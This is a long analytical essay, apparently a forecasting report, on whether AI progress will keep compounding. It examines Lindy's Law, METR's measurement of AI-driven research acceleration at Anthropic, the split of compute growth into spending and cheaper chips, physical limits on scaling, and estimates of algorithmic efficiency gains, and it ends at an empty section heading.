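If the data aren't enough to choose a curve, one option is to ignore the shape and ask how long trends usually last. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that anyone who treats AI progress as a black box should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has, a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. He dates the trend from 2019 and gives a 22% chance that it lasts less than two more years.

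The figure follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let t be its age and u the share of its life that has passed, which is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The whole life is t/u, so the trend ends within s years if t/u is less than t + s. The probability of that is

s / (t + s) = 2 / (7 + 2) = 22%

The same formula puts the median remaining life at t, or seven years. Alexander describes seven years as the average, but under this assumption the average is infinite, because a small chance of a very long life dominates it. If the average were seven years, a distribution from the same family (Pareto) would put the chance at 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

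The start date matters even more, because the rule concerns the time since the trend last changed shape, which was in 2024 according to Epoch AI's evidence.

| Assumption | Age of the trend | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Starts in 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Starts in 2019, average remaining life of 7 years | 7 years | 40% |
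| Starts with the first reasoning model, September 2024 | 2.2 years | 47% |

Here a trend "ends" when its shape changes in any way, including when it speeds up, so none of these figures is the probability of a plateau. The pre-2024 trend, for example, ended by getting steeper.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People began to ask how long AI progress would last once it had become conspicuous, and if trends become conspicuous late in their course, the rule overestimates how long they have left. The rule also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end in the next year as it ages, with the chance falling from 12.5% at age seven to about 9% at age ten. But a trend that consumes a growing share of something finite, such as money or electricity, becomes more likely to end as it ages.

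Alexander supports the rule with forecasts that predicted a levelling off too early, including the United Nations' projections of birth rates and official forecasts of solar power. Alexander chose these because they failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Alexander also describes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, then stayed at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. That history resembles Ge and colleagues' product of S-curves, and also leaves open whether a successor arrives in time. Alexander advises anyone who knows something about the process to model it instead of using the rule.

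### AI speeding up AI research

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

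The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Much of the baseline period falls after reasoning models arrived, so this acceleration is in addition to the one that Epoch AI found. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

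It is also unclear whether the line became steeper or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If a score normally gains 14 points a year but gained 28 in the latest year, a one-off jump implies a gain of 14 next year, while a steeper line implies 28. The latest year's total is the same in both cases, so forecasters have to tell them apart by the timing of the few releases within that year.

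METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the 80% estimate as tentative.

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger gain for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, and only the second has sped up. If algorithms normally supply a share w of progress, their speed-up m has to satisfy

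(1 − w) + w·m = 2

so m is 3 if w is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of each, and labour has to speed up by m². Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra takes m as 2 to 3 and gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Since easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra's guess for the present is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

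Another method gives a lower minimum estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output, if a line of code is still worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. This estimate is compatible with the estimate of about 10, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

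### What feedback does to the choice of curve

If better AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate depends on the level of capability already reached. A straight line with a break can't represent this because, as in Perron's method, it treats the change in slope as a one-time outside event.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson regards the first link as much stronger than previously thought. On the second, a doubling of speed without a matching rise in compute rules out the view that labour is useless without more compute, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress later. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up has to explain it through the third link, by arguing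 that ordinary research effort produced larger gains than expected. Davidson considers the evidence for ever-accelerating progress real but far from overwhelming.

The strength of the loop depends on the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If the ratio is 1, growth is exponential. If it is 0.9 and the latest doubling took 3.6 months, the next three take 3.2, 2.9 and 2.6 months, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three years. No real process can double infinitely many times, so the curve must eventually fail, but it could be the best description until then. If the ratio is above 1, because ideas are getting harder to find or compute is scarce, growth slows.

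Cotra's reasoning also implies that AI has to help more every year just to keep progress at twice its former speed, because the number of human researchers grows only at its old rate while each discovery takes more work. If AI's help stopped increasing, progress would slow towards its old exponential rate but wouldn't stop.

Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, four of these cases give the following horizons a year later:

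| Assumption | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | about 570 hours |
| Steady doubling every 3.6 months | about 270 hours |
| Return to METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days | about 100 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | about 90 hours |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about 2. The last two are practically the same number, but one curve is still growing and the other has nearly stopped, so telling them apart would take another year. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of twelve, and an interval that wide could contain all four rows. Distinguishing the curves in 2027 will therefore require METR or someone else to build enough tasks hundreds of hours long, with measured human times, before the models reach them.

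## Splitting the growth of compute into spending and cheaper chips

Training compute is the standard example of a compounding trend in AI, and forecasters who extend a capability curve usually assume that it will keep growing. But it is the product of two series that can behave very differently:

training compute = spending × compute per dollar

The logarithmic growth rate of compute is the sum of the rates for spending and compute per dollar, so an analyst can examine separately whether shocks to each one last. Chip designers rarely lose an improvement, but a company can cut its budget within a year.

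### What the two growth rates imply

Epoch AI reports that the compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and that the cost of training them is rising 3.5-fold a year. The share of the growth that comes from spending is

ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 1.25 / 1.61 ≈ 78%

Compute per dollar supplies the rest, growing by a factor of 5/3.5, or about 1.43, each year.

If developers stopped increasing their spending, compute would still grow by about 43% a year, and its doubling time would go from 5.2 months to about 23. If they halved their spending and then held it flat, compute would halve too, and cheaper chips would bring it back to its old level after ln 2 / ln 1.43, or about 1.9 years. By then the old trend would have reached 23 times that level. On a logarithmic chart, the cut would look like a structural break, with a drop followed by a much shallower slope.

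Compute has to grow 3,125-fold in five years to stay on trend. Cheaper chips would supply a factor of about 6, so spending would have to grow about 525-fold. Epoch AI puts the training cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about $500 million. A run on trend five years later would cost about $260 billion. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year when Epoch AI published *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* in May 2026, so that single run would take about a quarter of a year's spending at that rate. Growth in spending is therefore likely to slow at some point, even if no company cuts its budget.

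### Dates and definitions

Both growth rates come from a page that Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026. The fivefold figure covers language models that were among the five largest, from 2020 onwards, and has a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If the cost trend is exactly 3.5-fold, that interval means spending accounts for 70% to 90% of the growth in compute. The page doesn't include a start date or a definition of cost for the 3.5-fold figure.

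Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* gives an older estimate, that training costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016. This covers only the energy for the final training run and the share of the computer cluster's price that the run uses, not staff or earlier experiments. The estimate also includes image and game-playing systems. Dividing the 5-fold annual growth in compute by 2.4 would therefore mix different periods and kinds of model. It would also imply that compute per dollar doubles every year, which is faster than any direct measurement of chip prices supports.

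Two language models for which Epoch AI has estimated both compute and cost provide a cleaner check. GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3.1 × 10²³ operations and cost about $2 million, and Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ and cost about $500 million. Between them, compute grew 4.2-fold a year and cost grew 2.9-fold, so spending accounts for 75% of the growth and compute per dollar rose by 44% a year. Two models are a small sample, and rounding in GPT-3's cost alone could put the share anywhere from 72% to 79%. Still, the result is close to the one from the undated figure, so 78% is a reasonable estimate.

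### Chip sales and the installed stock

Chip sales can be split in the same way. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since it fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

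Epoch AI also publishes spending on each type of chip in each quarter. Adding up the quarters, and multiplying by its figures for performance per dollar, gives the following split:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
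| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

Spending accounted for about 85% of the growth in computing power in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Growth in computing power slowed mildly, from 3.8-fold to 3.1-fold, while growth in spending dropped from 210% to 63%. The difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up most new spending in 2025 and offered far more performance per dollar. An analyst who tracks only computing power can therefore miss a slowdown in spending for a year or so when a new generation of chips arrives, or overestimate one during a lull between generations.

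How much the installed stock grows after a fall in sales depends on how fast sales were rising beforehand. Epoch AI notes that sales have grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. Suppose again that a tenth of the stock retires each year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock comes to about 1.6 times the latest year's sales and grows at the same rate. If sales then halve, the stock still grows by 22% that year and, if sales stay at the lower level, by 16% the year after. It would shrink only if sales fell by more than 84%. But a forecaster who expected 2.5-fold growth would overestimate the stock by a factor of two within a year.

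### The part that compounds

Compute per dollar is the stronger candidate for a compounding series. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the combined processing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. A trend line fitted to the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025 rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. This is close to the 43% annual growth in training compute that remains after removing the growth in spending, although chips make up only about half the cost of a training run.

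Performance per dollar grew unevenly, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The recovery time of about two years after a halving of spending is therefore an average. Cheaper chips might make up for a cut just before a new generation in about a year, but they could take much longer if the cut came at the start of a period of slow improvement.

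The measure is imperfect because it uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real workloads may not reach, and a single price for most chips. Google and Amazon make chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch AI prices these at cost, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Peak performance may also understate progress on particular jobs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

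A comparison over nine years supports the trend. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as many operations. That makes it about 37 times more cost-effective, an improvement of 49% per year. The match with the recent rate is partly luck, since the comparison uses only two chips.

### Why a random walk suits technology costs

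Twelve quarters are far too few to show whether performance per dollar returns to a fixed trend line after a spurt or carries on from wherever the spurt left it. Farmer and Lafond got round this problem by pooling many technologies. They started with 66, dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, and chose the random walk based on the remaining 53. An analyst who applies their results to a new technology is therefore assuming that it will improve too.

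The study made 6,391 forecasts of technology costs, each starting from a past date and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used the average of the technology's previous five yearly changes. Dividing each error by that technology's own yearly noise made it possible to plot errors for transistors and milk on the same chart.

The errors kept growing with distance roughly as a random walk predicts, instead of levelling off as they would around fixed trend lines. Lasting gains are also more plausible for something like a chip factory, which keeps its ability to make good chips.

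In Farmer and Lafond's notation, Clements and Hendry's formula for the variance of a random walk's forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise in logarithms, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond add that an analyst who estimates K from the same short record should use Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution.

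The simple formula was still too optimistic. Squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year's change, the predicted errors matched the real ones for forecasts of nearly every length. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than the trend implied.

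They also found that faster-improving technologies are noisier. In a straight-line fit across the technologies, the noise K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, measured in logarithms. Hardware follows this pattern, with K at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for memory chips (DRAM).

### A five-year forecast

At 49% a year, performance per dollar rises 7.3-fold in five years. To put a range around that figure, suppose for illustration that K is 0.2 and that the analyst has ten years of data. The standard deviation of the error is

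0.2 × √(5 + 25/10) = 0.2 × 2.74 ≈ 0.55

A 95% range extends 1.96 times that distance on each side, or 1.07 in natural logarithms, which is equivalent to dividing and multiplying by 2.9. This gives a forecast gain of 2.5-fold to 21-fold.

The same 7.3-fold forecast has very different ranges under other assumptions:

| Model | 95% range after five years |
|---|---|
| Fixed trend line, known exactly, departures of 0.2 | 5.0- to 10.9-fold |
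| Fixed trend line, estimated from ten years | 4.1- to 13-fold |
| Random walk, K = 0.2 | 2.5- to 21-fold |
| Random walk, K = 0.2 estimated from the same ten years | 2.1- to 25-fold |
| The same, with shocks that partly carry over | 1.5- to 37-fold |
| Random walk, K = 0.32 estimated from the same ten years | 1.0- to 53-fold |

The gap between the two models widens the further ahead they forecast. After ten years, the range of gains is 36- to 80-fold under the known line and 9- to 310-fold under the random walk with K = 0.2. That K is probably too low for chips, because Farmer and Lafond's relationship implies more noise for a technology improving this fast. The bottom row uses the implied noise. The direct record also covers three years, not ten, and with that little data and K = 0.2, even the more generous normal distribution gives a range of 1.8- to 31-fold.

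The record ends at a peak in late 2025, just after Blackwell chips had taken over. If the next generation takes two years to do the same, a forecast that starts there will be too high for a while.

Even a 53-fold gain in compute per dollar would be far smaller than the 3,125-fold growth that the training trend implies. The uncertainty about chips matters for how fast compute recovers from a cut in spending, but makes little difference to whether the trend continues.

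### Physical limits

Growth in compute can also face limits that more spending can't quickly remove. Epoch AI has split the growth of training compute another way, into faster chips (41% a year), more chips (69%) and longer training runs (53%). Longer runs account for about a third of the growth, but runs can't keep getting longer forever. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed runs would last between two and nine months, and a two-month run that lengthens by 53% a year would reach nine months in about three and a half years.

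After that, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training compute can grow faster than the world's supply of computing power only if developers use a larger share of that supply for training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so taking over everyone else's chips would give them a one-time increase of three to five times their current supply. If training compute grows fivefold a year and new chip capacity 2.5-fold, the share used for training has to double every year, which would exhaust that increase in about two years.

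Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that the bottlenecks in chip supply in 2025 were advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. Electricity is another bottleneck. The chips that Epoch AI tracks would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice the average consumption of New York City. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's.

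Building time may be the hardest limit to overcome. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already started building most of the sites that could open in 2028. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and is now 1.5 million H100 equivalents. The largest planned site that Epoch AI's dashboard mentions, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the doubling time will lengthen to at least 11 months.

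Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* turned this into a forecast in 2025. Renting a few chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision and the result. Because returns are uncertain, investors prefer to expand in steps and see the results of each before paying for the next, so the delays add up. OpenAI's compute was then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times the forecast moves to about 2035.

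The slowdown has not yet appeared in spending. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But much of that money pays for capacity that companies ordered earlier, and under the 2025 forecast, training compute could keep growing fivefold for another year or two, so the forecast's central claim will be easier to judge in 2028.

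### What slower compute would do to capability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. Estimating the resulting delay requires a model of how compute affects capability.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built one from three assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Training and experiments take fixed shares of a developer's compute. When compute grows steadily for long enough, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to it, and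 so

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c depends on how strongly the horizon responds to compute. Both horizons and compute had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues concluded that c was constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along nearly the same straight line for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and they do not call the evidence decisive.

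The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. A model that succeeds half the time on one-month tasks then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because 80% horizons reach a given length later than 50% horizons, so more of their growth falls in the slow period. If spending stopped growing altogether, compute would grow 1.43-fold a year instead of fivefold. By the same rule, the growth rate would drop to 22% of its old value, and a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 32 months.

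Later evidence goes against the assumption of a constant c. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months in Whitfill and colleagues' data. Under their rule, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 23-fold a year to explain that, and it has not risen nearly that much. At the present pace, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027, before the slowdown they assumed, so the slowdown would delay longer tasks instead.

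The most likely explanation is that Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only input to better algorithms in their main model, an assumption they state openly. This assumption rules out AI speeding up its own development. In its study of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI assistance.

An appendix to the paper adds researchers' labour, which can include AI's, with a weight α between 0 and 1. The growth rate of the horizon is then proportional to

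(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) × growth of compute + (λ/β)α × growth of labour

where λ/β measures how much algorithms gain from extra research effort. Take λ/β as 1, and suppose that compute and labour start out growing at the same rate. Then compute growth halves and AI doubles the growth of labour. If labour counts for half of research effort (α = 0.5), the horizon's growth rate falls by only 12.5%. If labour counts for a tenth, because experiments are the real bottleneck, it falls by about 43%, nearly as much as in the original model.

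## Measuring gains in algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms are expected to soften the effect of slower compute growth, and forecasters usually assume they improve at a steady compounding rate of about threefold a year. This rate is harder to measure than chip performance per dollar because no specification sheet lists an algorithm's efficiency. Researchers infer it by comparing models.

### From a fixed score to a halving time

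The usual method is to fix a level of performance, such as a benchmark score, and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Suppose that minimum falls from 9 × 10²⁴ operations to 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. Efficiency has tripled, and the compute needed halves every

12 × ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 7.6 months

Researchers multiply the gain in algorithmic efficiency by the growth in training compute to get the growth in "effective compute". If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

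The algorithmic efficiency series, like a chart of the best model so far, can never get worse, so an analyst can test only whether it improves at a steady rate.

### Estimates from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

The best-known estimate dates from 2024, when Epoch AI compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 gives no rate for software efficiency. The latest figure from its staff is a personal guess by Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). It counts all stages of training and puts the gain at about tenfold a year,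 with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models rather than training them. Because newer models often generate more text per answer, they calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can run and which therefore sell close to cost. After they divided by the fall in hardware prices, a fall of about threefold a year remained. The raw price fall ranged from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group of models on a graduate-level science test to 31-fold for the strongest.

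The highest estimate is for catch-up progress, or how fast later developers reach a level that someone has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks and fitted a line to the least compute used at each level. The weighted average of the slopes gives an efficiency gain of 57-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold.

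The slopes ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, but no developer improved its algorithms that much in a week. Dropping Grok 3 still leaves a slope of about 3,000-fold, so the data at that level are too sparse to give a rate. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

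*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used ECI to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. It also found that comparing pairs of models directly can give implausible rates. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

All these estimates compare models from different developers, so compute, data and algorithms changed together. Researchers can use statistical models to try to separate their effects. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this for 809 models and found that, between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues also estimated about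 3.5-fold a year.

Experiments can change one thing at a time, and they give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of the public training recipes and public data sets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain in six years, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar shortfall when they removed improvements from a small model one by one. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the full set gave 7.9-fold. Extrapolating from small models to large ones, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

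| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin* | Pre-training, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | Running open-weight models, 2024–2025 | about 3-fold | 7.6 months |
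| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, by ECI | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Ho's guess | All training | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

### Why the threefold estimates may agree by accident

Several estimates from different kinds of data lie near threefold, but their agreement may not be strong confirmation. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (revised in February 2026) that three of them measure different things: Epoch AI's 8 months, the price study's threefold, and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

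Byrnes attributes the price result mainly to distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones trained on them, which are cheap to run. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes gains from merely keeping hardware busy. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because they are harder to coordinate, and then works its way back to 60%. An engineer might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the company has only recovered its earlier utilisation, and multiplying that gain by the growth in chips would double-count it. Such gains are also limited, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

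Byrnes estimates that core algorithms have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the transformer, which replaced older network designs from 2017, and a 2022 correction to how developers split compute between model size and data.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a recent program that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training cost about $43,000 then and costs $73 now, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this fall is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better algorithms and 2.5 from optimisation. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. On this rough split, better data account for 45% of the non-hardware gain (in logarithms) and better algorithms for 35%.

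In response to this objection, Ho agrees that much of the gain comes from data but counts better data as software progress, since it also lowers the compute needed. Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data supplied most of the gain, though Millidge saw algorithms starting to contribute more. Ho also cites an estimate that reasoning gave early models a gain on some benchmarks equal to that from about ten times more training compute. Byrnes treats reasoning as important but leaves it out of the efficiency count, so the 30% does not measure all progress.

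MIRI defends counting distillation in a catch-up rate because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. That is reasonable for estimating how soon a dangerous capability will take little compute to reproduce, but it doesn't help forecast the frontier, where no larger model exists to copy. Mertens and colleagues found a similar difference between frontier progress and catch-up. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, while the compute that major developers needed for a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. Multiplying a catch-up rate of 60-fold by the growth in frontier compute would therefore combine a rate for reproducing existing capabilities with one for advancing the frontier.

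Byrnes is right that the agreement between estimates near threefold is weak confirmation. The replies show that the total gain is still large, but its sources can run out at different times, because gains from optimisation stop at a ceiling and distillation depends on others building larger models.

### One discovery can look like a steady trend

Byrnes's objection to Epoch AI's 8-month estimate rests on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, and the gap kept widening with scale. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch to transformers gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency, the 2022 correction 3.7-fold, and everything else they studied 2.6-fold, for a total of about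 3,360-fold. The 2.6-fold gain, spread over the eleven years from 2012, is only about 9% a year.

A single discovery can produce years of apparent progress as developers scale it up. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that use the same algorithm but increasing amounts of compute. Whether their efficiency compounds depends on the reference model, since it grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

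Measured efficiency gains also depend on spending. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a 63% annual gain means that measured efficiency rises with compute to the power ln 1.63 / ln 4.1, or 0.35. If developers stopped raising their budgets and compute grew by only 43% a year from cheaper chips, the gain would drop to about 13% a year, even with no loss of algorithmic knowledge.

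The evidence for this comes from experiments that, as Ho points out, used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. Applying it to recent models means extrapolating about five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs whose benefits grow with scale. Scale dependence probably explains much of the progress up to 2023 and less of it since.

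### What happens when research slows

Even where gains come from new ideas, their rate depends on how much research people do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of efficiency growth into a baseline of 2.5-fold a year and compared it with the growth in research staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

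This allows a rough calculation of what a funding cut would do. Suppose that efficiency depends only on total research to date, that staff have long grown at this pace, and that AI adds nothing to their work:

| Research staff from now on | Efficiency gain in the first year | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.4-fold a year | 2.5-fold | about 100-fold |
| Stay at today's number | 1.9-fold | about 6-fold |
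| Halve at once, then stay level | 1.5-fold | about 3.4-fold |

Efficiency behaves like a stock, and research like the flow that adds to it. If research were halved, efficiency would keep rising, but more slowly each year, and most of the hundredfold gain would not occur. These numbers are uncertain. Tadepalli's 95% interval for how many times efficiency doubles per doubling of research runs from 0.45 to 2.52, partly because the underlying efficiency estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The staff and price data also cover different periods.

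Researchers also need compute for experiments, though it is unclear how much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight H100 chips, and a quarter needed almost none. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. But the catalogue counts only published experiments, not failures or later tests at full scale, and among innovations that did need substantial compute, the requirement rose 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea that works only at scale can look worthless in a small test. A company short of money could therefore keep finding small improvements but miss an innovation as important as the transformer.

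Data could run short even with generous funding. Patel and Han note that most of their data sets are selections from the same archive of web pages, so better filtering uses up a finite stock. They didn't test synthetic data (text that AI models write for training), which might extend that stock. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow rapid AI-driven progress but probably not stop it.

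### How firmly "compounding" is established

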